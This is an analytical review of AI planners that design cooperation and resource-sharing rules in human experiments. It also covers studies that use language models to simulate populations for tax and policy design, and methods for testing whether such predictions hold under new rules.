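In the voting games, players received new coins every round, so a bad round did not reduce what anyone had in the next one. In a fishery, by contrast, this year's catch affects how many fish are left to breed. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) tested an AI planner on such a resource in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*. The paper, first released as a 2024 preprint, draws on 4,952 participants. In its last experiment, the same groups played three games in a row, which gives some evidence of how behaviour changes as people get used to an AI-designed rule.

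### The common-pool game

Four players share a pool that starts with 200 units. In each round, the planner decides how much of the pool to offer each player. Players keep part of the offer as earnings and return the rest, which grows by 40% as it goes back into the pool:

new pool = pool − offers + 1.4 × returns

The pool holds at most 200 units and cannot recover once it is empty. To keep it at the same level, players have to return 1/1.4 of what they receive, or about 71%. With a full pool, a group that does this keeps 57 units a round, or almost 2,300 over 40 rounds. If everyone keeps all of the first offer, the group earns 200 units and the game ends.

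The researchers' own rules divide the pool by a formula that mixes equal and proportional sharing:

offer = w × R/4 + (1 − w) × R × c/C

Here R is the size of the pool, c is what the player returned in the last round, and C is what the whole group returned. Offers are equal when w is 1 and proportional to returns when w is 0. Offers in the first round are always equal.

In their preprint, Koster and colleagues show the players' screen after a round in which the players each received 50 units and returned 14, 0, 0 and 28. The 42 returned units grew to 58.8, which became the new pool. The table shows the next offers under three versions of the formula.

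| Returned | Kept | Next offer, equal (w = 1) | Next offer, mixed (w = 0.5) | Next offer, proportional (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 36 | 14.7 | 17.15 | 19.6 |
| 0 | 50 | 14.7 | 7.35 | 0 |
| 0 | 50 | 14.7 | 7.35 | 0 |
| 28 | 22 | 14.7 | 26.95 | 39.2 |

Under equal sharing, a returned unit grows to 1.4, but the player who returned it gets back only 0.35. Under proportional sharing, the player gets back all 1.4 as long as the pool is below its limit, so each player in effect has a private account that grows by 40% a round. However, the two players who returned nothing will never receive another offer. Proportional sharing also works less well when the pool is full, because extra returns then only reduce other players' offers. If three players return 36 units each and the fourth returns 50, the pool stops at 200 and the fourth player's next offer rises to 63. The other three get 46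 each, instead of the 50 they would have got if everyone had returned 36.

### What the planner learned

The first clones learned from 537 games. People played 303 of these under simple rules, mostly versions of the formula with a random w, and 234 under a prototype AI planner. In each round, a clone uses the four current offers, the four previous returns, the size of the pool and its memory of earlier rounds to predict what fraction of the offer its player will return.

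The planner trained on these clones to maximise the group's total earnings over 40 rounds, with no reward for equality. It has a memory, so, unlike the voting-based planner, it can respond to what a player did several rounds ago. It can also leave part of the pool unallocated.

The trained planner typically stops making offers to players who return too little, but only for one to five rounds. It then makes them a generous offer, apparently to draw them back in. It also divides the pool more equally when the pool is full. The researchers checked this in simulated games by misreporting the pool's size to the planner. When they understated it by 90%, the planner behaved much like the proportional rule, and when they overstated it, the offers became more equal. The preprint reports that the planner also sometimes excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount, which is harder to explain.

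The researchers then looked for a simple rule that would do roughly the same thing. They kept the formula but let w depend on the pool:

w = (R/200)^k

They tried about a hundred values of k on the clones and chose 22, which gave the highest earnings. With such a large exponent, the rule is close to proportional unless the pool is nearly full. The next table shows what it offers to a player who returned nothing in the last round.

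| Pool | w | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 50 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 150 | 0.002 | 0.07 |

Suppose the pool is full and one player keeps all 50 units while the other three return 36 each. The pool falls to 151, and the next offer to the player who kept everything is less than a tenth of a unit. Players can return only whole units, so this player is effectively excluded until the others have rebuilt the pool. Smaller values of k bring excluded players back sooner, but with too little to contribute usefully.

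### Experiments 1 and 2

In Experiment 1, 160 groups each played 40 rounds, with 40 groups under each of four rules. The researchers did not explain the rules to the players or say how many rounds there would be. They paid players for their earnings up to a randomly chosen round, so nobody could plan around the end of the game. The table gives inequality as a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone earns the same and close to 1 if one person earns almost everything.

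| Rule | Gini coefficient | Games that lasted 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | about 0.1 | 5% |
| Mixed | about 0.1 | 30% |
| Proportional | just under 0.4 | 60% |
| AI planner | just over 0.2 | 65% |

According to the paper, groups earned the most under the AI planner, about 150% more than under the proportional rule. Equal and mixed sharing had lower inequality mainly because most of their pools collapsed, leaving everyone with little. Under the AI planner, games that lasted to the end were more equal when the group earned more (a correlation of −0.5 between earnings and inequality). Under the proportional rule, the correlation was +0.69 because high earnings usually went to a few survivors.

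The AI planner did not sustain the pool for clearly longer than the proportional rule, but it kept all four players in the game more often. The paper reports that it did this in 55% of the games that lasted. That would be about 14 of the 40 games, although 22 games, or 55% of all 40, fits the percentages better.

The researchers discarded about 10% of games because a player dropped out. A player who will never receive another offer has little reason to stay, so the discarded games may have included some of the proportional rule's worst, which would make the rule look better than it was.

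Experiment 2 compared the proportional rule, the simple formula and the AI planner, again with 40 new groups for each. This time the researchers explained the two hand-written rules in words, but said only that the AI planner aimed to help all players make as much money as possible. The formula and the AI planner both led to higher earnings than the proportional rule, with no clear difference between them. Inequality was lowest under the formula.

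### Why the clones predicted an unseen rule

In simulations with the clones, the formula had done about as well as the AI planner, although the clones' training data contained no games played under the formula. In both experiments, the simulated games closely matched the human games in earnings, inequality, the number of active players and how long the pool lasted. Koster and colleagues conclude that their model of how people play could in theory be used to evaluate any new mechanism.

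That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because the formula was fairly similar to the rules the clones had learned from. In any single round, its offers exactly match those of the mixed rule for some value of w, and the training games covered the whole range from equal to proportional. The new feature was that w changed with the pool during the game. The clones had also learned from examples of the prototype AI planner, which changed its offers in more complicated ways. A designer with recordings from only one value of w would have had much less reason to trust the prediction.

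The result is still more impressive than accuracy on held-out games from familiar rules, because the sequence of offers was new and the players in Experiment 2, unlike those in Experiment 1, had read an explanation of the rule. The clones therefore seem to have captured how people respond to offers and to each other's returns, at least over 40 rounds. This is what we would expect if people's response function were fixed, and it left the designers little extrapolation error to correct.

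There are two reasons to be cautious about how much the clones achieved on their own. The comparison with human games is mostly visual and covers the spread of results across many games, so it does not show that the clones could predict a particular group's results. The researchers had also tried the planner on people before Experiment 1, and those exploratory games first revealed how well it worked. Experiment 1 used new participants, so the planner's success there is real, but the researchers had used both people and clones to identify it as a good planner.

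The clones' predictions about longer games are less certain. In simulations of up to 1,000 rounds, the pool lasted an average of 271 rounds under the AI planner, 105 under the proportional rule and 32 under equal sharing. The clones had learned only from 40-round games, so these figures depend on people responding in round 200 as they did in the first 40.

### Retraining the clones on 453 further groups

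By the end of Experiment 2, the researchers had data from 453 more groups, including people who had played under the AI planner and the simple formula. They added these games to the original 537 and trained new clones on all 990. They then trained a new planner on these clones. In Experiment 3, they compared it with the simple formula, using 80 groups for each.

The retrained planner led to higher earnings than the formula (p < 0.05) but also clearly higher inequality. The new clones had roughly predicted both results. In further simulations reported in the preprint, Koster and colleagues added a penalty for inequality to the planner's objective and found that reducing inequality also reduced earnings.

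It is unclear whether retraining improved the planner. The first version had only matched the formula, but Experiment 3 had twice as many groups per rule, so it could detect a smaller difference. The new planner's advantage over the formula would probably not have been statistically significant with 40 groups per rule. No experiment compared the two planners with each other. Besides changing the data, the researchers used larger networks for the new clones and gave the new planner a larger memory.

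The retraining also provides little evidence that people's behaviour had changed. In HCMD-zero, clones became worse at predicting games as the rule moved away from the one they had learned from. Here, the original clones had already predicted the results under the new rules quite well. Running the original and new clones on the same games from Experiment 3 could test for a change. If behaviour had shifted under the better rules, the original clones should predict those games noticeably worse than the new ones, though the new clones' greater size might explain part of the difference.

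Each player took part in only one of the 990 games, so retraining the clones on those games could not teach them how people play in later games.

### Which rule players preferred

Players rated the simple formula more highly than the retrained planner, even though groups earned more under the planner. They found the formula fairer and easier to understand, thought it did more to encourage cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again.

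These ratings are weaker evidence than the votes in the earlier redistribution experiments, because each player had tried only one of the two rules. The two groups also received different explanations of their rule. Players under the formula had read that it would share widely when the pool was large and favour those who returned the most when it was small, while players under the AI planner knew its goal but not how it worked. This would make the planner harder to understand, and players might have thought it less fair when it stopped making them offers for no obvious reason. Lower inequality under the formula could also have made it more popular. Repeating the experiment with players who knew only the goal of each rule would help to separate these possible causes.

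### Experiment 4: three games in a row

In Experiment 4, 40 groups played under the retrained planner and 40 under the proportional rule. Each group stayed together for three games, and the pool was full at the start of each game. A game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every further round. Games averaged between 27 and 28 rounds, so a typical group played just over 80 in total, twice as many as in the earlier experiments.

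Groups earned more under the AI planner than under the proportional rule in all three games. Between the first game and the third, earnings rose under the planner (p = 0.005) and fell under the proportional rule (p = 0.016). A designer who had tested only one game would have ranked the two rules correctly but underestimated the difference between them.

The clones could not have predicted either change, because they started each game with an empty memory and so predicted the same average result for the third game as for the first. The planner had trained on these clones, so its training did not prepare it for experienced players. Experience happened to improve the planner's results, but the clones would have overestimated how well the proportional rule worked in later games.

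The rise under the AI planner looks like adaptation. Players may have learned that returning more led to better offers, or that exclusion did not last long. They may also have learned to trust the other three people in their group, whom they played with in every game. General practice alone cannot explain the results, because it should have helped under both rules.

The fall under the proportional rule is more puzzling, and Koster and colleagues do not explain it. A player who was excluded early in the first game might have decided to keep the whole first offer in the next one. The instructions may also have contributed, because players under this rule read that the pool would last indefinitely if everyone kept 29% of each offer, but that an individual could do better by keeping more. The second point is doubtful, because when the pool is below 200, each extra unit a player keeps reduces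 that player's next offer by 1.4 units. Players under the AI planner received no such advice, so the difference between the two trends may partly reflect the instructions.

Experienced players could also learn to exploit the fact that the AI planner gives to excluded players again. Suppose the others keep the pool full, so that a player can keep 50 units, sit out some rounds and then receive 50 again. A player who sits out five rounds averages 8.3 units a round, less than the 14.3 that each member of a cooperative group can keep. A player who sits out only one round averages 25, which is more than cooperating yields. Rising earnings suggest that few players did this within three games. But Tacchetti and colleagues warn that learned mechanisms aren't guaranteed to withstand strategic behaviour, and that someone might well be able to train an artificial player to disrupt one.

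No group changed rules between games, so the experiment did not test whether people who had played under the AI planner would continue to return more without it. A further game under equal sharing for both sets of groups would have tested this. The experiment also did not include the simple formula, so it is unclear whether earnings under the formula would have risen with experience too.

### A planner that recommends links in a network

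Another planner influenced cooperation by changing who interacted with whom. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) placed 16 people in a network for 15 rounds. In each round, players could either do nothing or cooperate, paying 0.05 per neighbour to give each neighbour 0.10. The planner then recommended links to add or remove, and players could accept or refuse.

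The human model was much simpler than a behavioural clone. After the first round, each simulated player cooperated with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁ × neighbours + β₂ × cooperating neighbours + β₃ × share cooperating + θ))

θ describes how cooperative that player is by nature, and the β values are the same for everyone. Four other probabilities determined whether simulated players accepted a recommendation, depending on whether it would make or break a link and whether the other player had cooperated. The researchers fitted all these numbers to games played under the three comparison rules in the table, so their data included no games under the AI planner.

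| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No changes to the network | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random recommendations | 13 | 57.0% |
| Separating cooperators from non-cooperators | 11 | 61.2% |
| AI planner | 13 | 77.7% |

Cooperation started at an average of 69.5%, so it rose under the AI planner and fell under the other three. The AI planner almost always recommended links between cooperators and removed links between non-cooperators. In the early rounds, it also connected many non-cooperators to cooperators. It became stricter later, and non-cooperators ended up with few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated.

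Cooperation increased under this strategy even though people who did not cooperate earned, on average, at least as much as those who did throughout the game. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and conformity played a part. The simulated players could reproduce some of this behaviour without any theory of motives, because their formula made them more or less cooperative depending on their neighbours.

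As in the common-pool study, the researchers could replace the AI planner with a much simpler rule. The rule used only the round number and whether each player had cooperated. For example, it recommended breaking a link between a cooperator and a non-cooperator with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, it worked about as well as the AI planner. Dense networks alone could not explain this success, because cooperation fell under a planner that created similarly dense networks regardless of people's choices, and fell even faster under one that added as many links as possible.

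Each group played only one game, and the planner kept making recommendations until the end. The experiment therefore cannot show whether people would become less cooperative once they noticed that cooperating did not earn them more, or whether the network would hold together without the planner.

### Longer games with simulated players

The 2026 follow-up on networks of resource pools, *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, uses only simulated players. Each player sometimes copies a neighbour, and is more likely to if that neighbour earns more. For example, a player who earns 2 units less than the neighbour copies them 88% of the time. This rule comes from evolutionary game theory, not from recordings of people.

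In eight training runs without examples to imitate, the planner in this study never achieved lasting cooperation. Seven of eight runs succeeded when it could imitate three hand-written rules early in training: the equal rule, the proportional rule and Koster and colleagues' simple formula. No run succeeded when it could imitate only the first two.

The planner was trained on games of 200 steps on a fixed set of networks. In tests of 20,000 steps on new networks, it increased cooperation at first, but on some types of network cooperation later declined and inequality rose sharply. A simpler rule, based on the planner's behaviour and the number of neighbours each player had, remained stable on all four types of network. The simulated players followed the same copying rule throughout, so the planner's decline was not caused by a change in how they made decisions. If a planner for real people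 failed in the same way after long use, its designers could easily blame a change in human behaviour.

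## Populations simulated with language models

Researchers have begun to use language models as stand-ins for whole populations because a language model can respond to a description of almost any rule, whereas a behavioural clone can play only the game it was trained on. This could avoid the designer's circular problem, because a planner could try a new tax on simulated people before anyone had lived under it. But it works only if the simulated responses resemble those of real people.

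### Personas, census data and recorded choices

Developers train language models to continue text, much of it written by people about what they do and why. Without instructions, a model tends to give much the same answer every time, so researchers have to specify how the simulated people differ.

One way to simulate a population with a language model is to begin each prompt with a persona, a short description of the person the model should imitate. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) used personas such as a 32-year-old entrepreneur who works more than 60 hours a week and sees higher taxes as a punishment for success. They took ages, occupations and earning ability from US census data but matched each characteristic separately, so combinations such as age and occupation are only roughly right.

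A persona can also contain a theory of behaviour. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) wrote prompts that describe how far ahead a person thinks in a game, then chose the mixture that best reproduced real players' choices.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) described 160 psychology experiments in text, including more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 participants. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 to predict each choice from the text before it, and called the result Centaur. Centaur resembles a behavioural clone, but its input also includes a description of the experiment.

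### The LLM Economist

Karten and colleagues built a language-model version of the AI Economist, the system that designed taxes on self-interested simulated workers. In their main simulation, a small version of Llama 3.1 runs all 100 workers. At each step, a worker's prompt gives its recent income, tax and working hours, and the model replies with the worker's weekly hours, from 0 to 100. Income is hours multiplied by a fixed skill level, and the tax revenue goes back to everyone in equal shares.

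The same model also acts as the planner, using a second prompt. This prompt gives it the spread of incomes, the best tax schedule so far and the welfare that schedule produced, and tells it to change the rate in each of the seven US tax brackets by up to 20 percentage points. Welfare is the sum of the workers' utilities, each divided by the worker's income, which gives low earners more weight. The planner then waits one "tax year" while the workers adjust. It reached 62% of the best achievable welfare when a tax year lasted 8 steps and 90% when it lasted 128. The steps are not calibrated to the months or years that real taxpayers need to adjust.

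This design is partly a response to a weakness of the Saez formula, which treats the elasticity of income as a fixed input, although it may change with the tax rate. Suppose the elasticity always equals the tax rate, and the formula's other terms are G = 0.2 and α = 1.5. At a rate of 30%, the elasticity is 0.3 and the formula gives a new rate of 64%. Recalculating with an elasticity of 0.64 gives 45%, and the next round gives 54%. The results settle near 51%, so a government that applied the formula only once would set the tax 13 points too high.

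Karten and colleagues claim that their planner implicitly re-estimates elasticities as it goes. This is true in the sense that, like any trial-and-error search, it tries different tax rates and observes the resulting welfare. But their main results are for welfare, not elasticities, and the elasticities are those of the simulated workers. The census data determine how much these workers can earn, but not how they respond to a tax. Comparing their responses with how actual people's incomes responded to past tax changes would provide much better evidence.

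The planner's schedule raised simulated welfare by 93% compared with the US federal schedule. A schedule found by adjusting the planner's rates along a grid raised it by 114%. In a simpler version with three brackets, a tuned Saez schedule also did better than the planner's. Karten and colleagues claim in their abstract to improve on Saez solutions, but that cannot refer to these tuned schedules. They reasonably point out, however, that the tuning had to start from the planner's solution.

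The 93% also depends on a penalty the researchers introduced. In the seven-bracket version, the model judges whether each persona would be satisfied with its taxes, and a dissatisfied worker loses utility. The researchers set the penalty so that a mismatch of one bracket halves a worker's utility. In one example, the entrepreneur is satisfied because he keeps 68% of the next dollar, above his target of 65%, and pays 22% overall, below his limit of 25%. Part of the gain therefore seems to come from satisfying preferences already in the personas.

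In the three-bracket version, utility is an ordinary formula based on income and effort. One sample prompt includes the statement that working less has lowered the simulated worker's utility, so the worker needs to work more. With hints like this, the model is mostly searching for the hours that maximise the formula. The workers' response to a tax then comes from the researchers' equation, and the language model adds little information about people.

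### Reasoning about a rule nobody has tried

Manning and Horton suggest that the Lucas critique applies less to language-model agents than to older models, if it applies at all. Older models generate behaviour by fixed procedures, whereas a language model can interpret a new policy, reason through its implications and adapt its response. Lee (2026), in *Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, similarly sees an advantage in placing simulated agents in conditions that no historical data cover.

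The argument identifies a real difference between language models and behavioural clones. A language model can take the rule as an input along with the payouts, so it can respond differently to two rules even when the payouts so far are identical.

But a simulated response can change with the rule and still be wrong. A model that has the full text of a tax law simulates someone who has read and understood it, which few taxpayers have. It also answers at once, whereas parents at the Haifa day-care centres took weeks to respond fully to the fine. Online respondents given a similar story got the direction of the change wrong, and a model trained on what people write could easily make the same mistake.

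A model that correctly predicts more lateness in the Haifa study may only be repeating the published result, which many books and articles describe. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) cites a comparison in which an early OpenAI model's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. Earlier studies had used those scenarios, so they may have been in the model's training data. Matching results that a model may have been trained on gives little reason to trust its forecast for a new rule.

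In one version of Karten and colleagues' simulation, workers elect a new planner every year. The researchers argue that this mitigates the Lucas critique because the rules evolve with the economy. That does not seem to address the critique, because elections among simulated workers do not make their responses to a rule any more like those of real people.

### Unfamiliar games

Manning and Horton tested their agents on games that were almost certainly not in any training data. They started from a published game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for one shekel less than the other also receives a bonus of 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 should ask for 19, someone who expects 19 should ask for 18, and so on.

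In the original experiment, 62% of people asked for 17 or 18 and 12% asked for 19. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 19 in 87% of 1,000 runs without further instructions. *Take caution in using LLMs as human surrogates* (2025) reports that nearly all advanced methods fail to reproduce the spread of human choices in this game.

Too little variety among simulated players can mislead a planner even if their average is right. Suppose every simulated player contributes 5 coins, while half of the real players contribute 2 and half contribute 8. A penalty for contributing less than 4 coins would never apply in the simulation but would apply to half of the real players.

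Manning and Horton's mixture of prompts brought the agents' choices much closer to the human ones. Nearly half of the agents were told to think between one and three steps ahead, and about a third were told to vary between zero and five steps. The researchers fitted this mixture to the original game, then tried it on two versions with altered payoffs. Its prediction error was 84% lower than that of GPT-4o alone in one version and 71% lower in the other.

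Other agents were each instructed always to pick a certain number. The right mixture of these agents matched the data from the original game perfectly, but it predicted how people played altered versions of the game less accurately than GPT-4o alone did. Testing the mixture on more people playing the original game would not have exposed this problem.

For the largest test, the researchers defined a family of 883,320 games that varied the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the condition for winning it. In some games, for example, both players received the bonus if their numbers had an even sum. They drew 1,500 games at random and recruited about 4,500 people to play one game each. After exclusions, 4,249 people and 1,490 games remained. The researchers used the same agents as before, built months earlier. The table shows how much more probability the agents assigned to people's actual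 choices than other methods did.

| Compared with | Probability ratio in favour of the agents |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without special instructions | 1.54 |
| A standard model of limited strategic reasoning | 1.48 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.38 |
| The same probability for every choice | 1.22 |

Giving every choice the same probability (last row) predicted people better than GPT-4o alone, the standard model or the equilibrium did. The agents predicted better than all of these, but their advantage over equal probabilities was modest. People made the choice the agents rated most likely 24% of the time, in games with up to about 20 options.

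Because the games were a random sample, the average result should hold for the whole family. A planner, however, would choose a game for its predicted outcome. If the agents predicted far too much cooperation in 1% of games, their average accuracy would hardly change. But a planner who searched 1,000 games for the most cooperation would encounter about ten games with this error, and might well choose one of them.

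Because each person also played only once, the test measures extrapolation error but not adaptation or carry-over. Newer models reason much better than GPT-4o, but this may not help them simulate people in these games, many of whom think only a few steps ahead.

### Centaur and its critics

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on new participants and on altered experiments. One experiment changed the story of a task from spaceships to magic carpets. Another had participants choose between three options, whereas the training data covered similar tasks with two options or with more than three. A third used logic problems, which the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data. They scored each model by how much probability it assigned to people's actual choices. The table converts these scores into a typical probability per choice.

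| Test | Centaur | Llama before fine-tuning | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New cover story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic problems | 19% | 15% | none available |

Fine-tuning on human choices helped in every test. The specialised model did much worse with three options, so here the more flexible model also transferred better. For lotteries, by contrast, economic models transferred more reliably than black boxes. The range of Centaur's training data may explain the difference. Liang points out that a model that predicts imperfectly in many settings can be more useful than one that is very accurate in only one.

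However, most of these scores measure how well the model predicts a person's next choice when given their real choices so far. A planner has to simulate the whole game, with each simulated choice feeding into the next. Binz and colleagues did this in three experiments. In one of them, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that, in three tasks, the behaviour Centaur generated on its own differed systematically from human data. The two findings are compatible, because players can reach similar scores through different choices.

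Other critics doubt that Centaur imitates human thinking at all. Science (2025) reported objections that it can recall far more digits than people can, and respond faster. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that it models behaviour without cognition and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. If the model contains no account of why people act as they do, even a planner who cares only about accurate predictions would have to test them under new rules to know whether they still hold.

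In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) consider Centaur's main limitation to be how it understands instructions. This would be a serious flaw for a planner, who would have to describe a new rule to the model in its instructions. None of the tests in the table placed people under a rule for months or withdrew it afterwards.

### Predicting real policies

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, compared language-model forecasts with what happened to real policies. Their dataset, PolicyCast, contains 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. The models receive evidence from before a decision and predict whether the policy will pass, whom it will affect and whether each group will gain or lose.

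The test was to predict whether each of 99 bills passed, and 38 did. The score is the average of the success rate on bills that passed and the success rate on bills that failed, so guessing scores 0.50.

| Basis for the forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Text of the bill | 0.80 |
| Only whether it was a US federal bill | 0.86 |
| Text and earlier events | 0.89 |

A model with the full text did worse than a rule that ignored the text. Adding earlier events improved the forecast, but some of these events may reflect hindsight. The researchers checked 50 policies and confirmed 289 events, 229 of which came from analyses published after the date of the bill, when the analysts may already have known how it had fared. A system with several agents scored 0.96, but 64% of the bills dated from before its models finished training.

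A single prompt about all 34 interest groups predicted gains and losses better than a simulation with a separate agent for each group, though the simulation may look more realistic. Across three models, the difference was 0.07 to 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1. Letting the agents read one another's answers barely helped.

Le and colleagues also investigated why agents accepted one another's proposals. They reran each of 121 cases in which an agent had accepted a proposal, using different prompts. The agent took the proposed action in 5.8% of cases when the prompt left out the proposal, 35.5% when it included the full pitch, and 40.5% when it only named the action as an option, so the pitch's arguments apparently had no effect beyond naming the action.

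When a rule is tested on simulated people, the wording of the prompt can change how much avoidance appears. Asking the model whether a taxpayer would move income into next year reveals that option, so the simulation may show widespread avoidance, while a prompt that doesn't mention it may produce none. Real people have to discover such options themselves or hear about them from others.

PolicyCast tests forecasts about institutions rather than about how people behave under a rule. Its records of gains and losses come largely from expert judgements rather than measured effects on the groups concerned, and another language model extracted some of those judgements.

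### Pandemic rules and everyday routines

In *LLM Powered Social Digital Twins*, Koaik, Gupta and Sheikh (2026) compared their simulation with behaviour more directly. They simulated the response to COVID-19 restrictions in the United Arab Emirates with ten personas, who differed in nationality, occupation and attitude to risk. In each prompt, they gave the date and the strictness of the rules, and asked how likely the person was to go to work, use public transport and so on.

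The researchers then converted the average answers into predicted changes in movement, using phone-location data from Google. They fitted this conversion to the first year of data and tested it on dates from October 2021. The table compares the predictions' typical error, in percentage points, with that of a standard statistical model.

| Where people spent time | Statistical model | Simulated population |
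|---|---|---|
| Workplaces | 70.5 | 7.6 |
| Shops and recreation | 23.2 | 14.4 |
| Parks | 28.1 | 18.9 |
| Groceries and pharmacies | 28.3 | 45.7 |
| Public transport | 38.7 | 52.6 |
| Home | 6.1 | 15.4 |
| Average | 32.5 | 25.8 |

The simulated population had a lower average error, but only because the statistical model did so badly on workplaces. Without workplaces, the average error is 24.9 for the statistical model and 29.4 for the simulation. The test was also small, with ten personas on ten dates.

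Koaik and colleagues conclude that language models are useful for simulating deliberate decisions but simulate routines poorly. This fits the design, since the prompts contained no record of what a person had done the day before. Without that record, simulated people cannot form a habit under one rule and keep it under the next. Adding a memory of past behaviour might help, but modellers would still need evidence of how quickly real habits form and fade.

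The conversion step also brings back the problem that Lucas described. Without the conversion, the average error was 78.3, so the simulation relied heavily on data from people living under earlier rules. If people later tired of restrictions, the same persona answers should have been converted into different movements, but the conversion would not have changed.

The researchers also simulated one day in April 2020 under looser and stricter rules. The share of people staying at home was 73% under the looser rules, 93% under the actual ones and 95% under the strictest. These numbers are plausible, but nobody can check the 73% and 95% figures against real behaviour, because those rules were not in force that day.

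### Use in government and planning

Employees of the consulting firm PwC, not the government, wrote the study of the Emirates. The Emirati government announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to help draft laws and track their effects, but this doesn't show that the resulting forecasts are accurate. To show that, the government would have to publish predictions before a law took effect and compare them with what people did.

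Emergency planners have used simulated populations to examine their own plans, which is less demanding than predicting behaviour. In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) simulated 12,278 people at a university graduation ceremony and let five emergency-preparedness professionals change announcements, exits and threats while the simulation ran. When simulated people behaved unexpectedly, the planners could look up the reasons the model had generated. This led them to question their assumptions and notice weaknesses in their plans. Li and colleagues present the system as a place to reason together, not as a predictive tool. A planner can learn from a simulated misunderstanding of an announcement without knowing how many real people would misunderstand it.

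Lee also recommends using simulated populations alongside other methods, to generate and stress-test hypotheses. They have a much larger role in the LLM Economist, where the planner accepts or rejects a tax according to how the simulated workers respond. Karten and colleagues tried their tax schedules only on these workers. Manning and Horton tested predictions on people, but in games drawn at random rather than designed to achieve a goal. Neither team tested a rule on real people after it had scored well on a language-model population, as the Democratic AI team did with a rule that had scored well on behavioural clones.

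## Tests that can reveal a change in behaviour before deployment

Before launching a rule that scored well on simulated people, a designer can still learn a good deal about real people. It makes sense to start with tests that need no new participants and finish with tests on whole communities, because many rules will fail the early tests. No single test separates extrapolation error, adaptation and carry-over, but several together can nearly do so.

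In an invented example, a community plays the public goods game in groups of four. Each player has 10 coins a round, a game lasts ten rounds and the multiplier is 1.6. An AI planner proposes a new rule that splits the fund equally among only the players who gave at least 5 coins. Behavioural clones trained on games under earlier rules predict average contributions of 8 coins. Under the current rule, people give 6.8 coins in their first game, so the forecast gain is 1.2 coins.

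### Withholding whole rules

Designers usually check a clone on new people who played under the same rules as the people it learned from. A stricter check is to remove every game played under one rule, train the clones on the remaining games, and compare their forecast with what people did under the withheld rule. If recordings exist for several rules, this detects extrapolation error and requires only computing time. If the clones miss average contributions by 0.2 coins for new people under familiar rules but by 0.8 coins under a withheld rule, extrapolation error could easily cancel most of the forecast gain.

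Economists have tested models by predicting behaviour under real policies that were left out of the data used to fit them. Keane and Wolpin (2005), in *Exploring the Usefulness of a Non-Random Holdout Sample for Model Validation*, modelled American women's decisions about school, work, marriage, children and welfare. They fitted several models to data from five states with medium or high welfare benefits, then predicted behaviour in Texas, where benefits were low. They chose a very different state because a model is less likely to predict behaviour there accurately by chance.

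All the models fitted the five original states well, so their fit gave little basis for choosing between them. A fairly simple statistical model with a separate constant for each state predicted Texas best. But when Keane and Wolpin gave the five states Texas's lower benefits, the same model predicted that many more women would claim welfare and fewer would work. A model in which women plan ahead gave more sensible answers, with welfare use falling and employment rising by less than 5 percentage points. So besides testing a model on a withheld rule, the designer should change the rule inside the model and check that the predicted response makes sense.

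*The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* shows how to express the risk as a range. The method is to train a model on some data sets, test it on others, repeat this for many splits, and divide each error by the lowest error that any of the models could achieve on the new data. For predictions about lotteries, this ratio ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for a standard economic model and from 1.02 to 6.42 for a random forest, a common black-box method. Both could transfer almost perfectly, but the random forest sometimes did much worse. Liang cites a related finding that, for cash payments to families who meet certain conditions, structural economic models gave better policy recommendations in new settings than black boxes did.

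In its basic form, the method assumes that the new setting is a random draw from the same source as the old ones. The rule a planner chooses is not a random draw, because the search tends to pick rules for which the clones' predictions are too optimistic. The error on withheld rules therefore probably underestimates the error on the chosen rule. Withholding rules also can't reveal what people would do after longer exposure to a rule than the recordings cover.

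Schorfheide and Wolpin (2013) note in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out* that withholding data to test a model is suboptimal from a Bayesian perspective, but they defend the practice where researchers might otherwise keep adjusting a model until it fits. Developers of behavioural clones have plenty of opportunity to do that.

### When past data can identify the effect of a prediction

Data recorded under a single rule, however much there is, may contain no information about how people would respond to a change in that rule. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) worked out when past data can identify the effect of predictions that change people's outcomes, such as a lender's estimate of default risk.

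Suppose the community's planner also tells each player how much it expects them to give. Let x be the player's previous contribution and p the prediction, and suppose the next contribution is 1 + 0.4x + 0.5p. If the planner always predicts that people will repeat their last contribution, p equals x and the data lie on the line 1 + 0.9x. Three explanations now fit perfectly:

| Explanation | Formula | Forecast effect of raising every prediction by 2 coins |
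|---|---|---|
| Both matter | 1 + 0.4x + 0.5p | +1 coin |
| Only past behaviour matters | 1 + 0.9x | none |
| Only the prediction matters | 1 + 0.9p | +1.8 coins |

If a planner uses a fixed formula to make predictions from people's features, two people with the same features always receive the same prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no amount of data from such a planner can separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the features.

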